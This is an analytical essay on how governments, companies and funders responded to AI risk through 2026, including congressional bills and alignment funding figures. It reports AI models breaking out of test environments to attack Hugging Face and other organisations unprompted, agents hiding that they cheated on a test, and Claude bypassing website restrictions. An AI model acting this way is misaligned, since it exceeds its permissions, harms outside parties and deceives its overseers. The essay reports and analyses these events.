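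California also tried again. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It is binding but milder than SB 1047, and it has no shutdown requirement.

### Why governments changed course

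The change of president explains much of the shift in policy. Biden's White House had driven much of the international work, and one of its advisers said that the G7's code was "built heavily upon" promises that American companies had made to the White House. Many Republicans in Washington thought "AI safety" was a cover for left-wing policies on race, gender and misinformation, and the new administration disliked foreign regulation of American companies. Wei Dai had worried that AI risk would become a partisan issue, and at the top of government it partly did, even though Republican local officials had moved strongly towards regulation two years earlier.

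However, Trump's election cannot explain decisions made before it. France changed sides a year before he won, and Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before the vote. Kraus points to industry to explain France's change. The French AI company Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, and one of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been President Macron's digital affairs minister. O warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". In California, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Lobbying fits the timing of both decisions better than the election does, and it fits Gilens and Page's finding that organised interests affect policy, but this evidence doesn't prove that lobbying decided either case.

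Rivalry with China probably strengthened the reversal more than it started it. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, a week before a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused a record fall in the value of the American chipmaker Nvidia. A prominent Trump donor called the model "AI's Sputnik moment". Biden had also seen China as a rival in AI, but he discussed AI risks with its president while restricting its access to advanced chips, so rivalry does not by itself make a government give up on safety.

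The lack of a disaster can't explain why governments took AI risks less seriously by 2025, because there hadn't been one by 2023 either. But the evidence of AI's benefits had grown. By mid-2025 OpenAI was earning more than $10 billion a year, armies were using AI in drones, and governments were competing for data centres. ChatGPT had frightened people and shown investors how much money AI could make, and over the next two years the money became much easier to see than the danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought in 2025 that a major security incident could make governments take the risks seriously again.

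### Did concern rise steadily?

In Pew's polls, Americans' concern about AI jumped once, after ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off after 2023, even though the models kept improving. Hatz and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect further "substantial jumps" in officials' support for regulation as AI advanced. Judging by the public, an advance will produce such a jump only if people notice it. Anyone could try ChatGPT at home, whereas later progress showed up mostly in tests and in the work of programmers.

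Governments reversed course on AI while American concern about it stayed level, which is a problem for any forecast that treats public worry as the main force behind policy. Matthew Barnett, writing days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, correctly predicted that governments would act before a catastrophe. He also expected rules to tighten as AI grew more important, but US federal rules loosened.

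The pessimists' forecasts were not much more accurate. Governments created safety institutes and reporting rules without a disaster to prompt them, and two of the most important sets of binding rules arrived when official enthusiasm was lowest. The EU's duties took effect less than two months after the G7 statement that left out safety, and California's SB 53 followed eight weeks later. Laws take years to write and apply, so they tend to reflect the concerns of an earlier period. Someone judging by speeches in June 2025 would not have expected California to pass its law or the EU to keep to its timetable.

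These years also expose a gap in the condition $W + L < N$, which asks only whether a response comes in time. It has to last as well. If $D$ is how long a measure stays in force, it protects people up to the date $N$ only if

$$W + L < N \le W + L + D.$$

Biden's order came 11 months after ChatGPT ($L$) and lasted less than 15 months ($D$), so it would not have covered a dangerous model trained in 2027, however promptly Biden had acted. A president can issue an order quickly by acting alone, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. A forecaster in late 2023 who gave Trump an even chance of winning should therefore have given the order little more than an even chance of surviving to the spring of 2025.

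## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in 2025 that a major security incident might make governments take AI risks seriously again. Such an incident came in July 2026. In the middle of the month, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but did not say whose it was. On 21 July, OpenAI said the attackers were its own models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), the company had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, when they escaped the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

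Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during security tests (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*). Meta revealed another case a week later.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on the test. The incident was much closer to what people worried about AI had been describing than a faulty chatbot or a deepfake, though it was not loss of control in the extreme sense that Bengio and colleagues use.

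### From the first letters to December

The table counts from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Step | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | House cybersecurity subcommittee | Letter calling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a briefing | 13 days |
| 3 August | 15 Republican state attorneys general | Letter demanding that OpenAI keep all relevant data | 13 days |
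| August | 51 House Democrats | Letter about the incidents | Within 6 weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two-week pause of some training announced | 4 weeks |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Public resignation with a warning of extinction | 7 weeks |
| 10–15 September | Senators from both parties | Talks on a safety bill gain momentum | 7–8 weeks |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Bill to ban superintelligence | 7–10 weeks |
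| 20 September | OpenAI | Pause of training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October | 9 weeks |
| 29 September | Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Statement that the Senate talks are at a standstill | 10 weeks |
| 29 September | White House and AI companies | Voluntary commitment on safety | 10 weeks |
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee | Hearing on "rogue" AI agents | 10 weeks |
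| October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed; demands for testimony | 12 weeks or more |
| 3 November | American voters | Democratic victory in both houses of Congress | 15 weeks |
| 4 December | European Commission | Press report that it plans formal investigations of both companies | 19 weeks |

The table includes the election because it may affect legislation, not because the incidents caused the result. It omits two other steps from this period because they were not responses to the incidents: an executive order President Trump signed in June, which asks AI companies to let the federal government evaluate new models before a wider release, and a new AI law in Illinois.

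The disclosure drew attention within a day and official inquiry within two weeks, but no binding law had followed by early December, more than 19 weeks later. That is not yet slow by historical standards. The American nuclear regulator took 17 months to adopt its emergency planning rule after Three Mile Island, and the same lag would put a federal AI law in December 2027. The response looks slower when measured from November 2025, when Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its AI to automate most of a campaign. More than a year had passed since that report without a binding law.

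There had been no enforcement either, but it may come before any new law. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. Even so, Europe could ask these questions only because it had spent five years on a law before there was an accident to investigate. Katja Grace had similarly suggested writing cautious rules before an emergency.

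American officials also turned to older laws. The FTC's inquiry, which began that summer, concerns possible breaches of consumer protection law, and CBS News reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents. In October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI on 29 September under a California law on access to computers. The group sought not damages but a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit baseless, though it accepted that the breach was serious. Such cases can proceed without new legislation from Congress, but judges would have to apply laws that assume a human intruder. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the Senate hearing, expected "a lot of confusing case law".

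### What the companies changed

The companies changed their practices before governments changed any rules. They paused some evaluations to add monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). On 2 September, Anthropic described its response to the incidents and introduced a system for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without storing their data (Kovacs, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, 2026). In October, it disclosed that its Claude models had also submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in the company's own use. It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

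OpenAI went further and paused training twice. The first pause covered some *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error. The second covered all training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI has also begun to require a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough.

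These changes support Evan Hubinger's hope that a warning shot would sway the more safety-conscious laboratories, since both companies did things they would probably have called impractical a year earlier. But the pauses were short, and the second followed an incident about a month after OpenAI announced the first. The Associated Press points out that the companies were also still racing each other. After fixing the fault behind one escape, a company can go back to building a more capable model, which may escape another way.

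A company can also change course more easily than a legislature can. OpenAI didn't need outside approval to begin its pauses, and nobody outside the company could have made it extend them. On the Senate floor, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would restrain themselves when doing so might lower their share price.

### The resignation and the Senate bill

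Congress paid most attention in September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months. He gave up his shares to speak publicly, and on 8 September he warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and other employees publicly agreed with him. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, who then called for urgent action.

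The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing together Republican senators Cruz and John Thune and Democratic senator Klobuchar, who had disagreed about AI. It says Congress had ignored similar warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and others since 2023, but paid attention this time because Hubinger confirmed Coxon's within hours.

The resignation probably sped up the talks on an AI safety bill rather than starting them. The timing suggests it had some effect, since Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported two days later that senators might introduce a bill the following week. But the new draft built on a similar bill that Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).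 Congress had also held hearings on AI since 2023, so "ignored" is too strong.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also cited the escapes when they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. They could point to these incidents instead of relying on predictions of extinction.

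By the end of September there were at least six competing proposals.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Energy Department testing | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
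| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require an off switch; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Give developers a legal duty to prevent harm; let the government block unsafe models; override state laws |
| AI Safety Board | Mark Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Set enforceable standards; give the board access to models 45 days before release |
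| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes the Senate draft as the proposal most likely to pass that year, although senators already disagreed about how far it should go. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) calls its central idea a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and this was one of the hardest points to settle. Many Republicans wanted one national rule instead of 50 state ones. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed replacing state laws with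 a weak federal standard.

### Why the talks stalled

The House had only four more days in session before the election when Coxon's warning reached it. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the chance to act before the election had nearly gone.

Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson, who had the most power over when regulation would come, also saw no need to hurry. Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax". Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes how the industry's increasingly urgent warnings met this resistance. Executives asked for regulation but did not persuade Trump, who thought it would ruin them.

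On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that they had no agreement. Cruz said his committee could now work on a bill only after the election, in the "lame duck" weeks before the new Congress took over (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Cruz blocked it because he thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges".

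Meanwhile, Trump had lunch with the heads of the leading AI companies. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he and the executives signed a commitment making each company responsible for developing its technology safely. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." But the signers also agreed that it might make sense to turn the commitment's steps into law over time. Although the commitment was not binding, this openness to legislation was a noticeable shift from the "hoax" post two weeks earlier.

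At the next day's hearing, which Altman declined to attend, senators from both parties asked whether slowing down would help China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue AI agents run free in its economy. China had begun regulating AI before ChatGPT came out, which gives Gallego's point some support. But a government can tightly control agents at home and still build more powerful models as fast as it can, which is what worries Ernst.

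One of the witnesses was Marius Hobbhahn, whose 2022 story had imagined a series of AI incidents that each dropped out of the news. "These are our warning shots," he told the senators. Unlike the incidents in his story, the July incidents were still being discussed in Congress ten weeks later. But as in the story, officials had so far produced letters, hearings and promises but no rule that would stop a similar test.

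The calendar explains only part of the delay. Congress met again after the election, but in December Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still described AI bills waiting in committee and members planning for January. Democrats may also have had less reason to accept a weaker law in November, since they were about to control both houses and would then have a better chance of passing a stronger one.

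### Why July, and not the earlier incidents?

In early August, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a post in the newsletter Digital Spirits, pointed out that little about the July incidents was new. It described five earlier cases, including ones in which AI systems had carried out most of a hacking campaign, broken out of a test environment and helped to steal government records. Few officials had reacted to them.

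| Case | Who wanted the attack? | Who brought it to light? | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hackers use Claude for 80–90% of a campaign, reported November 2025 | The hackers | Anthropic, in a dedicated report | Front-page news, then one hearing shared with other topics |
| Attack on nine Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | A human attacker, using Claude and ChatGPT | Small security firms | Little |
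| Escape from a test by Anthropic's Mythos model, disclosed April 2026 | Nobody outside the test | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | Little |
| Attempt on a Mexican water utility, reported May 2026 | A human attacker, but Claude picked out the control systems | The security firm Dragos | Little |
| Ransomware attack run by an AI agent from start to finish, reported July 2026 | Criminals still at large | The security firm Sysdig | Little |
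| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Letters from Congress and the states in 13 days |

The post gives two reasons why the last case drew attention. It made a good story, because a machine escaping from a laboratory is familiar from science fiction, and the AI companies, which had authority on the subject, made a point of saying it mattered. The Mexican attack did far more damage, exposing hundreds of millions of records, but Anthropic never gave it a prominent announcement of its own. The post concludes that people should design ways to bring important incidents to officials' attention instead of trusting that the worst ones will be noticed.

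The messenger's authority can't be enough by itself, because Anthropic also announced the Chinese campaign prominently and the news soon faded. Congress also did less about Hinton's warnings than about the Coxon affair, although Hinton had more standing than Coxon. If the messenger mattered in September, it was probably because the summer's escapes had made the message easier to believe.

Another explanation is severity, which a footnote in the post partly accepts. OpenAI's model showed a hacking ability that the others had not, which may be why officials wrote to OpenAI in particular. But the Mexican attack did much more harm, so severity explains the response only if officials reacted more to what the OpenAI incident implied about future AI than to the damage. Some did, including Hawley and Blumenthal, whose letter was about what agents had shown they could do.

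The incidents also differ in whether anyone could be held responsible. American officials can do little to a Chinese state hacking group or to unknown criminals, and the victims in two of the cases were Mexican. OpenAI is an American company, so attorneys general can investigate it and Congress can question it. This difference, which the post does not discuss, explains the first responses well, since both letters of 3 August went to OpenAI. It also explains why the Mythos escape, which had no outside victim to complain, drew little notice.

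The earlier incidents may have had more effect than they seemed to, so it may be wrong to count them as ignored. If concern builds up gradually, as Grace thinks it usually does, the sixth incident may produce a response only because there were five before it. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote of removing "lingering" doubts, which implies that earlier evidence had already removed some.

An approaching election might have made politicians more eager to act in August than they had been in November. But it cannot explain the contrast between the ransomware case, which Sysdig reported on 1 July, and OpenAI's disclosure 20 days later, because political conditions were almost the same.

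Six cases are too few to separate the remaining explanations. In the Hugging Face attack, an AI acted without human direction, the victim was an outsider, an American company was to blame, and that company admitted it. None of the earlier cases had all four features. The cases were also chosen after it was clear which had drawn little reaction. A better test would be an equally serious attack that a company played down, or a minor one that it publicized heavily. Small details can determine whether people remember an incident. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told the Senate hearing that the attempt on the water utility failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. If it had succeeded, the warning might have come two months earlier.

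### What the election changed

Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Control of Congress lets Democrats write laws, investigate the administration, block its nominees and bargain over spending.

The investigations are the safest forecast for 2027, because they don't need Trump's signature or any Republican votes. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas his party would issue. Subpoenas can force companies to produce documents but not to make their tests safer. Before the election, Gallego had proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu had pitched the idea to House Democratic leaders, who had not decided. Some members disliked it because it might encroach on existing committees.

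The morning after the vote, Hashim made the bolder forecast that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include tough safety standards, mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws. He thought Congress might even consider *strict liability*, which makes developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless.

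Hashim based part of his argument on the Senate vote count. Most bills need 60 votes, and he thought the Democrats could end up with 56 seats, so they would need only four Republicans. Hawley already supports mandatory testing, and other Republicans may feel freer to defy Trump after such a heavy defeat.

He also expects politicians to fear the AI industry less. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by political committees focused on AI, of which $44.4 million came from committees that favour stricter rules. Two of these committees targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. This is weaker evidence of the committees' influence than it seems, since candidates on the losing side of a landslide often lose regardless of who advertises against them. But politicians may still be impressed by the record, and what they believe about the industry's money affects how they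 vote.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any law has to survive a presidential veto and that the administration still wants light regulation. He sees this as a reason for Congress to write a modest law that Trump would sign. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also notes that Trump keeps his veto.

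Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If Democrats held 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, the most Hashim thought possible, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Four Republican senators might plausibly support a safety bill, but it would be much harder to find 11 willing to publicly overrule their own president.

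The forecast therefore depends mostly on Trump. If $p$ is the chance that a strong bill passes both houses, $s$ the chance that he would accept it, and $o$ the chance that Congress would override him if he did not, then the chance of a law is

$$p\,[\,s + (1-s)\,o\,].$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and $o$ is 0.1. The chance of a law is about 58% if Trump would probably sign ($s = 0.7$) but about 30% if he probably wouldn't ($s = 0.3$). Someone who agrees with Hashim about Congress can therefore still reject his forecast because they disagree about whether Trump would sign.

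Hashim gives some reasons to think Trump would sign: he hates losing, he may replace the advisers who steered him towards the AI industry, and the companies may soften their opposition to avoid angering Congress. The September commitment's remark about future laws adds a little support for this view, but everything Trump said earlier that month counts against it. Trump might also sign a weak bill and veto a strong one, in which case Londono would be right about the kind of law that can pass, even if Hashim is right that one will.

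A law by spring 2027 would come about nine months after OpenAI's disclosure. Among the national rules in the historical cases, only the COVID-19 lockdowns came faster. That pace is possible because several bills were ready before the escapes or soon after. Trump's June order and the Obernolte–Trahan bill both predate the escapes, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* had already questioned the bill's chances. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were ready before the problem and the politics were.

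The technology journalist Casey Newton is less confident. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises his comparison with social media, which Congress never meaningfully regulated despite public anger after the 2016 election, leaving the job mainly to judges and juries. He warns that stopping a local data centre is much simpler than regulating AI, since the company can build it elsewhere. The comparison with social media is imperfect, because Democrats have won both houses this time and the AI bills already exist. But AI regulation through agencies and courts has already begun, with the FTC inquiry and the California lawsuit.

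Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. This forecast is safer than Hashim's, partly because it sets no date. Sanders, who wants a pause on advanced AI, asked in December whether members of Congress would "wake up fast enough". A law that passed in April 2027 would still need regulators, standards and time for companies to comply. In the EU, duties for general-purpose models began to apply 20 months after the political deal on them. At that pace, an American law agreed in April 2027 would begin to apply in December 2028, more than a year after the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers.

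## Money and people for alignment research

Donors and researchers can respond to AI risk without waiting for Congress, and their response is easier to measure than politicians' concern. Spending on alignment research and the wider field of AI safety rose from tens of millions of dollars a year around 2020 to probably more than a billion in 2026. Most of the money came from a few people who were already worried, so the increase is a poor guide to what society would do by default.

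### How much money there is

The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports its funding commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with estimates of what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Older figures are rougher and cover different things.

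| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $40m | Effective altruists' spending on AI safety, estimated by the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10–50m | Spending on reducing AI risk, estimated by Toby Ord |
| 2024 | $168m | Coefficient Giving's own commitments |
| 2025 | $351m | Coefficient Giving's own commitments |
| 2025 | About $570m | Sum of the eight funders for which Manifund gives a figure |
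| 2026 | Over $1bn | Coefficient Giving's own commitments, as it expected in September |
| 2026 | About $1.85bn | Sum of all 13 funders' expected giving |

The two sums count some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. The last figure also includes some uncertain amounts. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of it, but by November it had not published a list of its AI grants. Longview Philanthropy has removed its $200 million target from its website, and the Swiss funder Macroscopic's $100 million also covers other causes. Without these three, the total is still about $1.3 billion, more than twice the 2025 sum.

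Government budgets are harder to find. An online reference page, *Safety Research & Resources*, lists $100 million for Britain's AI safety institute, $50 million for Canada's and $10 million for America's, but it isn't clear how many years these sums cover. Britain's institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. Part of that money comes from philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year of work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

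AI companies don't disclose what they spend on their own safety teams, and their outside giving has been modest. The leading developers' joint AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with a little over $10 million and now seems to be winding down. But in October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years, though the work will cover security as well as safety.

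All of this is small compared with the AI industry. By mid-2025, OpenAI alone was earning more than $10 billion a year, about 18 times what the eight funders gave that year.

### How many people do the work

The most detailed count measures the staff of organisations that work on AI safety in full-time equivalents. In 2022 it found about 300 people doing technical research and 100 working on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. By 2025 there were about 600 in technical research and 500 in the other group. Only five of the 70 technical groups on the 2025 list had existed at the end of 2015.

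The count is too low in some places and too high in others. It leaves out many university researchers and Chinese groups, but it includes all 25 staff of a Cambridge institute where perhaps a quarter work on the most advanced AI, and it lists one organisation twice. Still, it shows the growth of government teams, which the spending figures mostly leave out. About 135 of the 1,100 people counted in 2025 worked for the British and American government institutes or the EU's AI Office, none of which existed in 2022.

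Todd estimates in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that thousands of people work full time on reducing the risks, while more than 100,000 work to bring about advanced AI sooner. His first group is broader than the one counted at 1,100 because it includes people who prepare for engineered pandemics. Even if the first group numbered 5,000, the second would be more than 20 times as large.

Funding for alignment research has grown faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose about sixfold in two years, while the headcount rose less than threefold in three years. Some of the new money pays for computing power and higher salaries, but much of it is for people organisations haven't hired yet.

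### What was forecast

Optimists expected safety work to grow as AI became more powerful, and Rohin Shah and Thomas Larsen expected a warning shot to lead to more of it. Most of these forecasts didn't include amounts or dates, and the few that can be checked against a number are narrower in scope.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff in 2025, from a trend fitted in 2022 | 484 | About 620 |
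| Main 2026 grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $14–28m | $63m recommended |
| First grant round of Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform | $15–25m | About $45m expected |
| Navigation Fund's giving to AI safety | $20m a year | Apparently never materialised |

The first three forecasts were too low. Part of the gap in staff may come from a more complete list of organisations, but the grant rounds exceeded estimates their organisers had made only months earlier. Much of this is due to Moskovitz. SFF had previously distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but in 2026 Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million. He also backed Lightcone Commons. Even a forecaster who understood AI perfectly could have missed these totals by not knowing what Moskovitz would do.

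Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for speeding up do fit the optimists' view. It cites rapid progress in AI's abilities, AI agents that write software, and AI companies' extraordinary revenue growth. Its giving more than doubled in 2025, when several governments were backing away from AI safety. Visible progress evidently had a strong effect on Coefficient Giving, but it had already worked on AI risk for years, so its response is little evidence of how donors who didn't already take the danger seriously would react.

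Some newer funding is closer to a default response. In September 2026, Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, announced a $5 million safety fund whose interests include escapes from test environments. The timing and subject suggest that the summer's incidents partly influenced the fund, as Shah and Larsen would have predicted. However, most of the growth began before those incidents, and applications for SFF's main round closed in April.

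The OpenAI Foundation may be an example of funding that grows almost automatically, because its stake in OpenAI gains value as the company's products succeed. It can afford a great deal of safety research, but it may be less eager to fund campaigns that would slow OpenAI down.

### Why the forecast affects what to fund now

If much more money is coming, an early donor should avoid paying for things that later donors could buy just as easily. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) explains why an hour of work can be worth far more at one time than at another.

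Ord's main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness". People see distant dangers poorly, so early researchers may choose the wrong problem, or one that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. Later researchers will also have better tools. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Other kinds of work are better done early. Changing a field's direction matters more before it has gone far the wrong way, and a skill or an efficient organisation is useful for longer if it is developed sooner. Recruiting can bring in people who recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse. He was least sure about what he called serial depth, where each stage of research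 must finish before the next can start. Extra money and people can't shorten such a sequence much.

A simple model shows how the choice depends on the forecast. Suppose that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value, so that an extra dollar is worth less in proportion to what others are already spending. Let $E$ be other donors' yearly spending now and $F$ their yearly spending later. Let $q$ be the value of early work relative to equally funded later work, which is below 1 because of nearsightedness. If later money cannot do the early work, a dollar spent now is worth

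$$\frac{q/E}{1/F} = q\,\frac{F}{E}$$

times as much as a dollar saved for later. Take a donor in 2019, when others spent about 40 million dollars, and use Ord's tenth for $q$. If the donor correctly expects spending of 1.85 billion in 2026, spending now is about 4.6 times as good as saving. If the donor expects spending to stay at 40 million, spending now is only a tenth as good. The two choices are equal if spending will grow tenfold.

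This advantage applies only to work that has to start early. A researcher who entered the field in 2019 had seven years' experience by 2026, and donors could not buy that experience with a grant made in 2026. Funding an experiment in 2019 has no such advantage if anyone could repeat it in 2026 with better tools, because it then competes with everything donors fund in 2026.

The formula also treats the date of the danger as known, but research planned for 2030 would come too late if an AI escaped control in 2028. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that because nobody knows when each risk will arise, people should, other things being equal, prefer earlier work and work on risks that might come early.

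When Ord wrote in 2014, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading researchers. He proposed spending about a decade on recruiting, training and choosing a direction, with more research on specific dangers after that. That decade is over, and some forecasts now leave very little time. If AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may, a student who begins a four-year doctorate now will finish too late. If AI transforms the world in 2038, Ord's more recent median, the same student would have years of useful work ahead. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing which work will help against a distant threat, should also matter less now than in 2014, because researchers can experiment on systems much more like the ones they worry about.

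Coefficient Giving thinks a wave of new donors may be coming but doesn't know when or how large it would be. It thinks money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. The money may take longer still to affect research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which catalogues 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely move together and that one tends to trail the other by years.

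### Money, people or political will?

By 2026 many people in the field thought that money was no longer the main constraint. Coefficient Giving wrote that it was limited mainly by staff time, and that promising projects outnumbered the people available to work on them. People who wrote memos for a February 2026 summit of leaders in the field broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than funding.

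Yet many people want to join the field. Many training fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and organisers expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026, about twice the field's total workforce in 2025. Small projects can still struggle to get funding. One new grant programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications and its reviewers endorsed 91, but its $1 million paid for only 33. The shortage seems to be of people experienced enough to judge grants, supervise newcomers or run an organisation. Funding can help produce more of them, though slowly. Kairos, which supports student groups and other routes into the field, has raised $50 million to fund this work for two years.

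Others think the bottleneck is political will. They argue that companies already know many useful precautions and don't take them. When the organisation SaferAI scored companies on how well they manage risk, Anthropic scored highest, with 35%. A company that adopted every best practice found in the industry would have scored only 59%, but that would be a large improvement and require no new research. Advocates of this view also point out that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every person who tries to persuade officials.

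The summit's leaders expressed similar priorities in a survey about which areas most needed significantly more resources. They favoured advocacy, policy and governance, pressure on companies, and relations between the United States and China. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 areas. But just 59 people agreed to share their answers publicly, and one critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their views and then recommended influential memos to them. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. The survey also took place five months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

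Ryan Greenblatt's estimates are the main attempt to quantify political will. For the 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, he raised his estimate of the risk of AI takeover under Plan A, which involves close cooperation between governments, from 7% to about 19%. He kept his estimate for Plan D, which relies on a small team inside a company, at about 45%. The plans' definitions also changed somewhat. Zvi describes the new Plan D as a race to superintelligence, roughly the path the world was already on.

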